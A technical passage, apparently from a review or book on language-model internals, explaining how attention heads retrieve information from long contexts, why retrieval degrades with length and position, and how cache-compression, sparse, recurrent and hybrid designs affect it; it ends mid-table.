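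Each attention head received a context score for every generated token. The score measured how similar the final-layer vector at the current position was to the average final-layer vector of the 10 percent of document tokens that the head attended to most. A low score means that the head attended to the wrong passage or that the model did not keep the information the head retrieved. Each feed-forward layer received a different score, based on how much it changed the next-token probabilities obtained by applying the unembedding matrix at that point.

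Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in faithful responses. The heads with the largest differences tended to be those whose OV circuits copy tokens, with a correlation of 0.41. Late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in unfaithful responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers add too much stored knowledge, while information from the copying heads gets lost. In their analysis, this loss caused unfaithful responses more often than heads failing to attend to the right passage did.

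They tested this by adding noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, by amplifying the late feed-forward layers. Both changes made faithful responses less likely, and both had a larger effect than the same changes to other heads and layers. This shows that disturbing these components can harm a good answer, but natural errors may arise differently. The feed-forward score is also a rough measure of stored knowledge, because it counts any change in the prediction, including one that improves the grammar or favours the document's answer.

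Jin and colleagues had found, by contrast, that disabling late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL barely affected its choice between two capitals. The models and tasks were different. A long response contains many words that the document does not determine, so feed-forward layers can introduce stored facts at more points.

A weighted combination of the two scores can flag unfaithful responses. On the annotated data, the best version ranked a randomly chosen unfaithful response above a faithful one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best existing method and 50 percent for guessing. On a second dataset the figures were 79 and 71 percent.

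Sun and colleagues also used the combined score during generation, amplifying the copying heads and weakening the late feed-forward layers whenever the score passed a threshold. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. Because the method changes several heads and layers in a single run, it may suffer from the interference that JuICE avoids by running the model twice.

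## How position and length limit retrieval

A model can answer incorrectly even when the document is accurate and contradicts nothing the model learned in training. For example, a model that finds the notice period in a two-page contract may miss the same sentence in a 300-page one. A longer text contains more tokens that compete for a head's attention, and it can put more distance between the fact and the question.

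### The dilution of attention

A head's attention weights sum to one, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that the token a head needs has a score of s, and that N other tokens each have a score of 0. The needed token's weight is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + N)

If the right token's score exceeds every other token's by s = 4, its attention weight is 0.35 among 100 other tokens but only 0.005 among 10,000. The head still ranks the right token first by the same margin, but 99.5 percent of its attention goes to other tokens. To bring the weight back to 0.35, the right token's score has to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

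Some real distractors score above 0. In one calculation in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a token of text that resembles the answer passage adds 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token of text that does not. If a tenth of the distracting text is similar, it contributes about 97 percent of what the distractors add to the denominator. A contract with twenty clauses about notice periods may therefore be harder to search than a much longer one with a single such clause. *UNREAL* (2026) supports this with a test that always included the answer passage. Adding passages that a search had retrieved for the question lowered the test score more than adding the same number of random passages.

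Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution inside a model. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the code of the document that answers it. Training used 256 documents at a time, and the tests used up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. In layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit of the code, they separated the part of the attention output that came from the right document:

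| Documents in the context | Right document's share of the attention output | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The attention output as a whole shrank by only 36 percent, so later layers still received a vector of fairly normal size, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents. Some heads picked out the right document more often than the model answered correctly. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for 33 percent of the questions.

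Distance cannot explain this decline, because position numbers restarted with each document, which put all the documents at about the same distance from the question. Dilution does not explain all of it either, because a larger collection also contains more documents that nearly answer the question. Even a conventional search model, which compares each document with the question separately, fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent on the same collections. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent.

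In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when Qwen3 8B had to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5 percent, but they gave it much less attention.

### Rotary position embeddings

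Distance affects attention scores through the rotation of queries and keys mentioned earlier, known as rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position m:

(a, b) → (a cos mθᵢ − b sin mθᵢ, a sin mθᵢ + b cos mθᵢ)

θᵢ = base^(−2i/d_head), for i = 0, 1, …, d_head/2 − 1

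When a head compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the difference between the two rotations matters. Pair i adds the following to their dot product:

|qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (m − n)θᵢ)

where φᵢ is the angle between the two points before rotation.

OLMo 2 7B has 64 pairs per head and a base of 500,000. Its fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, while its slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens. A fast pair can help a head tell the previous token from the one before it, but it matches content poorly at a distance. If a query and a key match perfectly in the fastest pair before rotation, that pair adds almost its full amount to the score when they are six tokens apart and subtracts almost as much when they are three apart. A slow pair contributes nearly the same amount at any distance within an ordinary document.

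Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, reasoned that heads that retrieve over long distances must rely on their slow dimensions. They gave three models questions with 20 documents each, one of which contained the answer. In the heads that attended most to the documents, they zeroed some of the 128 dimensions. Zeroing the 32 fastest dimensions lowered average accuracy by at most about 2 points. Zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it from 54 to 15 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 57 to 37 percent in OLMo 2 7B, and from 59 to 1 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

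In Llama, the damage also depended on how far the answer was from the question. Zeroing only the 16 slowest dimensions reduced accuracy from 60 to 14 percent when the answer was in the first document, but did not reduce it when the answer was in the last one, just before the question. Qwen's accuracy dropped to about 20 percent wherever the answer was.

In June 2026, Bayram repeated the experiment with tighter controls, using the random passphrases described earlier. The table shows how often OLMo 2 7B recalled the passphrase from 4,096 tokens of text after Bayram had zeroed some dimensions in its 30 strongest retrieval heads:

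| Dimensions zeroed per head, of 128 | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 |

Over 4,096 tokens, the 32 slowest dimensions each rotate by at most about 12 degrees, so a match in them keeps at least about 98 percent of its contribution to the attention score.

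Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads of the same layers did not affect recall. Zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised OLMo's perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9 percent, so these dimensions mattered mainly for retrieval. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same change reduced recall to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by 10 percent. Recall fell in all five models that Bayram tested. The size of the drop is hard to compare between models because it depends on how many retrieval heads the experimenter alters. In Qwen2.5 14B, recall fell by 4.5 percentage points when Bayram altered 30 percent of the detected heads and by 97.5 points when he altered all of them.

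Developers often raise the base to extend a model's context, since a larger base slows the rotation. The larger base does not seem to prevent retrieval heads from forming. Bayram counted 47 in Llama 3.1 8B and 42 in Llama 2 7B, whose base is 50 times smaller, though the two models differ in many other ways. The dependence on slow dimensions also seems to limit retrieval at long range, by leaving a head with far fewer than 128 useful numbers for telling the right passage from thousands of others.

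### Attention sinks

When nothing in the context matches its query, a head tends to attend to an attention sink, the kind of default token described earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50 percent of all attention, even if it only marks the start of the text. According to the guide, heads learn during training to send unneeded attention there because the first token is always present and always in the same place. It is also the only token that every position can attend to under the causal mask.

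Researchers have begun to trace how attention sinks form. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps at around layer 2. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the length of that token's vector increases sharply at the same layer, and suggests that the long vector triggers the sink. The details vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components responsible in GPT-2, but models that lack one or another of them still have sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and also found weaker sinks at other tokens, which form mostly in the middle layers.

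An attention sink with a fixed score takes a smaller share of the attention as the text grows, so it adds little to dilution in long contexts. If a sink with a score of 5 joins the earlier example with 100 other tokens, it takes 49 percent of the attention and cuts the needed token's weight from 0.35 to 0.18. With 10,000 other tokens, the same sink takes 1.5 percent and makes almost no difference. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that losing half of the attention to a sink hurts more at a million tokens than at four thousand, because each useful token has less to begin with, but this assumes that the sink keeps its share as the text grows.

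A sink can also be useful, since its small value vector lets a head write very little when it finds nothing relevant. Gollapudi and colleagues tried to use this by adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts as a sink with no value vector. With 10,000 documents, the share of correct answers rose only from 0.2 to 2.5 percent. The constant reduces every document's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't raise the correct document's weight relative to the others.

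This role may explain why, in the needle tests by Wu and colleagues, retrieval heads often attended mostly to the first token when a model made up an answer. A head that does this adds little information from the document, but the rest of the model can still produce a plausible answer from what it learned in training. The heads' attention to the first token may not have caused the made-up answers, because an earlier failure, such as a query that lacked the right information, could have caused both.

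### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, and varied where the document containing the answer appeared. The models used information at the beginning or end of the context better than information in the middle. This became known as the "lost in the middle" effect.

Later models show it less clearly. In the experiment by Chiang and Yogatama, the unmodified models had the following accuracy, in percent:

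| Model | Answer in 1st document | In 10th | In 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |

OLMo and Qwen did slightly worse in the middle, while Llama got steadily worse towards the end.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the effect follows from the architecture and exists before training. Information from an early token can reach the last position through many chains of intermediate positions, and the last token's own information stays in its residual stream. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. In Qwen2 0.5B, this disadvantage grew over the first 100 training steps. That is a very small part of training, so the result shows where the bias may start, but not how much remains in a finished model.

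Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested newer models on school arithmetic problems. They put each problem either at the end of a long context or in the middle, and filled the rest with other arithmetic problems. In one version the other problems came with worked solutions, and in another they did not. Accuracy on 50 problems, in percent, was:

| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
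|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |

When solved problems surrounded the target, three of the four models did about equally well in both positions. Qwen2.5 7B, an older and smaller model, fell from 94 percent to zero. When the surrounding problems were unsolved, all four newer models did much worse in the middle, even in a short context.

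The low scores may come more from models solving the wrong problem than from failing to find information. In an earlier set of five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought all nine models in the study to within 4 points of their usual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test the beginning of the context, so their results don't establish whether the original pattern of higher accuracy at both ends still exists.

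The favoured position also depends on the task. When documents conflict, earlier evidence tends to contribute more to the answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found this in all seven models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Length remains a problem even where position matters little. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Models that accept equally long inputs can also differ greatly in retrieval accuracy. In MRCR, a harder relative of the needle test, a model must find one particular passage among several that are almost alike. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* listed scores for a version with eight such passages. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5 percent.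 GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

The ordinary needle test is easier than many real searches because the question usually repeats words from the needle. *NoLiMa* (2025) removes most of this overlap. In one example, a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there.

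The formula for dilution suggests why length hurts more here. Suppose that a repeated word gives the right token a score of 10, while a link through general knowledge gives it only 6:

| Other tokens, each with a score of 0 | Weight with a repeated word | Weight with a knowledge link |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The head finds the answer in a short text whether the match is strong or weak, but in the long one the weaker match receives almost no attention. A passage that mentions Dresden for some other reason would make retrieval harder, because it offers the literal match that the right passage lacks.

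Published scores are consistent with this explanation. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared two small models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering test. The scores below are in percent:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
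| Qwen2.5 7B, conventional questions | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, conventional questions | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B both lost about a tenth of their score on conventional questions as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5 7B lost more than half of its score and Qwen3 4B lost most of it. Both models often failed to make the connection even at 4,000 tokens, so length is not the only difficulty.

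### Sharpening the scores

The most direct remedy for dilution is to make scores grow with the length of the text. If a head multiplies all its scores by c · ln N, a token that leads the others by Δ receives the weight

a = 1 / (1 + N^(1 − cΔ))

When cΔ is greater than 1, the weight rises with N. With c = 0.43, a lead of 4 gives a weight of 0.97 among 100 other tokens and 0.999 among 10,000. A lead of 2 is too small, so the weight falls from 0.34 to 0.22 over the same range. Without scaling, it would fall from 0.07 to less than 0.001.

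When Gollapudi and colleagues trained their model with this kind of scaling, it found the right document among 10,000 about 17 percent of the time, up from 0.2 percent. The conventional search model found it 20.2 percent of the time. The right document still received only 2 percent of the attention in layer 19. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports larger gains on artificial tests. At 64,000 tokens, scaling raised one model's accuracy from 1 to 100 percent with a single needle, and from zero to 83 percent in a harder version with several keys. On a task that required tracing variables through the text, accuracy rose from zero to only 21 percent.

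Scaling cannot correct a wrong ranking. If a distractor scores higher than the right token, multiplying both scores widens the gap between them. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that no single scaling factor suits every head. A head that averages over many tokens, as some induction heads do when they count, could lose that ability if its attention became too sharp.

DySCO, the method Ye and colleagues published in February 2026, raises only selected scores. Before generating each token, it runs the model's middle layers once to find where the query-focused retrieval heads attend. It selects the tokens that receive most of this attention, up to 8,192 of them, and adds ln β to their scores in every head, which multiplies their weights by β before the softmax rescales them. In the example with 10,000 other tokens, if β is 10 and DySCO selects the needed token along with 99 others, the needed token's weight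 rises from 0.005 to almost 0.05.

DySCO needs no training. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3 8B's score by 3.5 points on MRCR (a relative gain of 22 percent), 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents (18 percent), and 3.5 points on checking claims about whole books. Ye and colleagues had tuned its settings on MRCR, so the other two gains are better evidence. Choosing the right heads also mattered. On the path task with 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 19 percent without DySCO, 33 percent with it, and 20 percent when randomly chosen heads selected the tokens. Selecting the tokens once and keeping them for the whole answer gave 23 percent, presumably because each step of the path needs a different link. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised accuracy on this task only from 1 to 2 percent.

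Other methods adapt the model to each prompt. The 2026 paper with the NoLiMa scores above adjusts the rotary embeddings for each question, which raised Qwen2.5 7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2 to 29.1 percent and Qwen3 4B's from 4.0 to 8.3. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) instead trains the query matrices briefly on the prompt itself, leaving the stored keys and values as they are. If the loss is −ln a for the right position, a training step moves the query in the direction

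k* − Σⱼ aⱼkⱼ

where k* is the key at the right position and the sum is the average key, weighted by attention. The step therefore moves the query towards the right key and away from whatever the head currently attends to. It helps most when attention is widely spread, since the average key is then far from the right one.

### Training and building better retrieval heads

Researchers can also try to strengthen the heads themselves. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled. They then trained the model to prefer the first answer. The method, RetMask, needs no human ratings, and the requests averaged only 64 tokens.

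The training still improved results on long texts. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's average score at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Training against a copy with other heads disabled gave 47.19, so roughly a third of the gain did not depend on retrieval heads. The clearest improvements were in citing sources (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages by relevance (from 13.73 to 18.16), though both scores remained low. Scores on simple recall were already at 95 and hardly changed.

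Other models gained less. Qwen3 8B rose from 44.73 to 45.62 at 128,000 tokens, but disabling random heads instead scored slightly higher, at 45.86. Two versions of Olmo 3 7B gained about half a point each at 64,000 tokens. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how retrieval is distributed across heads, because the method worked best in models where a few heads did most of the retrieval. In the other models, disabling the top heads presumably produces a less useful bad example.

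Developers usually divide a layer's attention among many narrow heads. In October 2026, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* reported that models with fewer, wider heads and the same total number of parameters did better on long-context tasks. The researchers used RULER, a set of 13 tasks that includes several kinds of needle test, with 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. A three-billion-parameter model scored 35.9 out of 100 with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, and 50.9 with eight heads of 512. After further training on instructions, the scores were 48.3 and 58.5. Performance on short tasks did not decline.

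The researchers trained only one three-billion-parameter model of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the gain suggests. They trained three of each at 0.6 billion parameters, where the average rose from 31.3 to 41.2 but individual runs varied by several points. In these smaller models, widening only the queries and keys to 512 dimensions raised the average to 37.8, while widening only the values left it at 31.3. Retrieval therefore seems to be limited more by finding the right position than by carrying information away from it.

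Rotary embeddings may be part of the reason. In the layers that can attend to the whole text, these models rotate only 64 dimensions of each head, and even the slowest completes a full rotation in about 540 tokens. A narrow head therefore has 64 unrotated dimensions for matching over long distances, while a wide one has 448. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they found that wider heads gained more from training on long texts even when the attention matrices stayed fixed, and that sharper attention did not fully explain their advantage. They suggest that wide heads make it easier for the embeddings and feed-forward layers to adapt to long contexts.

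## Retrieval with restricted or replaced attention

An attention head can retrieve any earlier token only because the model stores every token's keys and values in a KV cache. Each new token enlarges the cache, and at every step each head has to compare its query with every key in it. To reduce the memory and computation this requires, researchers have restricted what heads can read or replaced most heads with less demanding mechanisms. These changes also test how much of the attention mechanism is needed for retrieval.

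### What the cache costs

The memory that one token takes up in the cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × d_head × bytes per number

where the 2 counts the key and the value. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, but every four heads share one set of keys and values (grouped-query attention), so a layer stores only 8 sets. With 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, and a context of 1,048,576 tokens takes 137 gigabytes. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, give the same figure and note that it exceeds the 80 gigabytes of a single GPU. The model's weights take only about 16.

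The computation grows too. At that length, the model's 1,024 heads make more than a billion comparisons between queries and keys to produce one token. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) converted the measured speed of three open-weight models into cloud prices. Generating a token with a context window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 times as much as with a window of 16,000 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

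### Shorter caches for most heads

If only a few heads retrieve information from far back, the others do not need the whole cache. DuoAttention, one of the first methods to use this idea, keeps every token for retrieval heads. For the rest, which Xiao and colleagues call streaming heads, it keeps only the attention sinks and a few hundred recent tokens. To sort the heads, they gave each set of keys and values a gate α between 0 and 1:

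output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to sinks and recent tokens

They then trained only the gates, on texts with ten hidden passkeys. The training rewarded low gate values but penalised any change in the model's final vectors at the passkeys, so a gate stayed high only where distant tokens affected those vectors.

In 2024, this let a long-context version of Llama 2 7B pass the needle test while keeping a full cache for 25 percent of its heads. A version of Llama 3 8B needed a full cache for 50 percent, but passed with contexts of up to about a million tokens. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 in the first model and 1.67 in the second. Sharing keys between heads probably explains part of the difference, since the software can delete a shared key only if no head in the group needs it. If a quarter of all heads needed the full text and were spread at random over groups of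 four, 68 percent of the groups would contain at least one such head.

*Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) scores heads on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into two classes. Its method, HeadKV, gives every head a small basic budget of cached tokens and divides a shared pool in proportion to the heads' scores. The questions used to score the heads required some reasoning as well as copying, such as working out which of two people is younger and then finding that person's favourite thing. With an average of 128 cached tokens per head, Llama 3 8B scored 32.0 on a set of document questions, compared with 32.9 with the full cache. It scored 30.4 when the heads were scored on literal copying alone.

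Both methods choose the heads in advance, which works less well when the model's task changes. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that did about equally well on a programming test with a full cache. Under DuoAttention, the ordinary version stayed fairly stable, but the version trained to reason at length got much worse. Its reasoning often went wrong, and it reached the length limit without an answer. A method that dropped individual tokens from all heads tended to cause repetition loops.

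Du and colleagues kept the gates but trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems that the model could already solve. Choosing heads this way shrank the cache by 20 to 60 percent, depending on the model and task, with almost no loss of accuracy. These savings are smaller than those for document questions, which suggests that long reasoning uses more heads.

The newest of these methods, *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026), chooses heads separately for each prompt. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly each one attended to a single earlier position over a whole answer, then tested how well attention at one token predicted that ranking. The rank correlation was 0.58 for the last token of the prompt and 0.77 for the first generated token. On programming tasks, the first generated token gave only 0.41 because answers open with about five tokens of formatting,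 but the first token with real content gave 0.77.

PeekKV therefore lets the model generate up to that token with a full cache, then divides the memory among the heads. To decide which tokens a head keeps, it calculates how much the head's output would change without each one. If the head gives token j a weight of aⱼ, and o is its weighted average of all the values, removing the token changes that average by

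Δo = aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) × (o − vⱼ)

A token with half of the attention can therefore be safe to delete if its value is close to the average. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B. StreamingLLM is an older method that leaves every head only the sinks and recent tokens:

| Method | RULER, 10% of cache | LongBench, 1.5% | Tool calls, 20% | Programming, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
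| StreamingLLM | 19.0 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| HeadKV | 80.6 | 47.3 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
| PeekKV | 89.9 | 48.7 | 40.0 | 72.0 |

On RULER, choosing the right heads mattered more than choosing the right tokens. Using the prompt's attention to select tokens instead lowered PeekKV's score by only 0.6 points, but using it to select heads as well lowered the score by 11.2. The tool-calling column shows that a method can preserve document retrieval and still perform much worse on other tasks. Deleting tokens according to the current answer is risky in a conversation because the next question may need different tokens. Go and Park leave that problem to later work.

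### Why a fixed-size memory cannot copy everything

Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, avoid the growing cache altogether. They keep a state of fixed size and update it after each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The model never looks at earlier tokens again, so anything it may need later has to be in h. This limits copying, as Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved by counting. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, while a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L texts of length L. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it gives the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. For random texts,

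share copied correctly ≤ 2ᵇ / D^L

Suppose the state holds 1,000 bits and the earlier passphrase, in which each character has 36 possible values, is made much longer. The state can store a passphrase of up to 193 characters. At 194 characters, the model can recall the whole passphrase correctly at most 13 percent of the time, and at 200, less than once in ten billion attempts. Attention avoids this limit only because its cache grows with the text.

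Real states are far larger than 1,000 bits, and ordinary text is easier to compress than random codes. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that even a thousand 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But the question usually comes after the document, so the model has to store every detail someone might ask about.

In practice, recurrent models failed well before they reached this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero just past 50 letters, while the transformers' declined gradually. Mamba had not learned a procedure that worked on longer strings. Lack of space cannot explain the failure, since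 a thousand random letters contain only about 4,700 bits. Pretrained Mamba models were also worse than Pythia transformers of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book, although Mamba had lower perplexity on general text.

An average over general text can hide such a weakness. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and separately measured performance on tokens that completed a pair already seen in the context but uncommon in training, such as a surname after a first name. These were 6.4 percent of all tokens but accounted for 82 percent of the gap between attention and the alternatives. At about 355 million parameters, a transformer had a perplexity of 1.98 on these tokens, compared with 3.82 for RWKV, a recurrent design. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better (10.51 compared with 10.62). These experiments predate most current recurrent designs,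 but the counting argument applies to any state of fixed size.

### Hybrid models

Many current models combine the two approaches. According to Belcak and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 27B has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, for each layer of full attention. Gemma 4 31B alternates full attention with layers that read only the last 1,024 tokens, and Step 3.7 Flash uses windows of 512 tokens in three layers out of four. At a three-to-one ratio, only a quarter of the layers need a cache that keeps growing. Hybrids still show growth, however. Qwen 3 Coder Next has the same layout as Qwen 3.6 and showed the steepest relative rise in cost. MiniMax M2.7 still uses full attention throughout.

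Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled all the attention heads in three hybrid models, and every model scored zero on a needle test of up to 4,096 tokens. Repeating the text and the question, a technique that can help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. In Jamba, which has one attention layer in eight, keeping about 15 percent of the heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Without any attention, Jamba lost only about 7 points on a set of basic language tasks but 42 on multiple-choice exam questions. The multiple-choice format may account for part of the 42-point loss, since the model has to find the letter of the right option.

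Michalak and Abreu also altered the attention weights in RecurrentGemma 2B while it generated its answer. Restricting attention to the needle raised accuracy from 50 to 86 percent, presumably because no other tokens competed for attention. When they spread the attention evenly over the needle's tokens, accuracy fell to 4 percent. Retrieval therefore depends on attending to the right word within the needle as well as finding the needle.

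These ablations show that a hybrid relies on attention once training has given it that option. They cannot show what its recurrent layers would have learned without attention. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, come closer to testing that. They ranked the 512 heads of Llama 3.2 1B by how much disabling each one hurt the lookup of values by key. They then kept the top few, replaced all the others with recurrent units, and trained the result to imitate the original. Scores are in percent, and the last column is relative to the original model:

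| Attention heads kept | Key-value lookup | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 101.9 |
| 512 (original) | 99.3 | 78.6 | 100.0 |

The recurrent units could replace attention entirely for general-knowledge questions, but not for retrieval. The web-page results are better evidence than the key-value lookup results, because the researchers had used that lookup task to choose the heads. With ten heads, they could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with little loss. Much of a large state may therefore serve to make up for missing retrieval.

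The retained heads work in pairs. In a list with lines such as "scallops:50", an early head gathers the word and number into the vector at the line break. A later head finds the line break that matches the question and fetches the number from it. This resembles the lookback pattern, in which the model stores an address beside the information it may need.

Learning a task from examples depends less strictly on attention. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) searched for function-vector heads in small hybrids, treating recurrent units as heads too. In Zamba2, which stacks the two kinds of layer, and Hymba, which runs them side by side, the strongest function-vector heads were mainly in the attention parts. When prompts had no examples, adding the average outputs of these attention heads helped much more than adding those of the recurrent units.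 But Mamba, which has no attention, also had units that carried the task. Mamba2 learned from examples as well but barely responded to this intervention, so it probably represents tasks in another way. A task such as "give the capital" also contains little information, so a fixed-size state can hold it easily.

The best mixture may depend on how the model has to search. In the synthetic tests of *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids needed fewer examples than either pure design to learn to retrieve by matching a short sequence of tokens, and they handled longer inputs better. Pure transformers were still better at retrieving by position.

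### Learned sparse attention

A head can also save computation by reading only a few tokens, chosen anew for each query. A fixed pattern, such as reading every hundredth token, would miss most needles. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention methods, describes the Routing Transformer, an early design that chooses tokens by content. The Routing Transformer groups similar vectors, and each query reads only the keys in its own group. With a million tokens in 1,000 equal groups, a query needs about 1,000 comparisons to find its group and another 1,000 within it, instead of a million. Other designs use a small scoring network to rank the earlier tokens with little computation, and the main heads then read only the highest-ranked ones.

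Good selection also reduces dilution, because fewer tokens share the head's attention. But if the selector misses the needed token, that token gets zero weight and the head can't recover it. Sorting and scoring also take time, and Singh warns that the overhead of grouping can cancel the gain at moderate lengths. Du and colleagues point out that sparse methods don't necessarily save memory, because they often still store the full cache in case any token is needed later.

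### A separate component for copying

In October 2026, Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that copies tokens straight into the prediction. At each step, this "copy-paste head" forms a query from the model's final vector and compares it with one stored key for each earlier position. A softmax turns the scores into weights αⱼ, and the probability of copying a token is the total weight of the positions where it occurs. The model then mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

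P(w) = (1 − λ) P_ordinary(w) + λ Σⱼ αⱼ[xⱼ = w]

The bracket again picks out the positions where the token is w. The model computes a new λ at each step. For the passphrase, suppose λ is 0.9, the head puts 95 percent of its weight on "k", and the ordinary prediction is uniform over 36 characters. The model then gives "k" a probability of 86 percent. In the terms used for ordinary heads, the component has a QK circuit but no OV circuit, because it takes the token directly from the text and does not have to encode it in a vector.

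Godey and Artzi trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without this component. In the sliding-window version, each layer reads only the last 256 tokens, and the hybrid adds some layers with full attention. The needle was a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. BABILong hides several facts in the text of books and asks questions that combine them:

| Attention | Needle, without | Needle, with | RULER, without | RULER, with | BABILong, without | BABILong, with |
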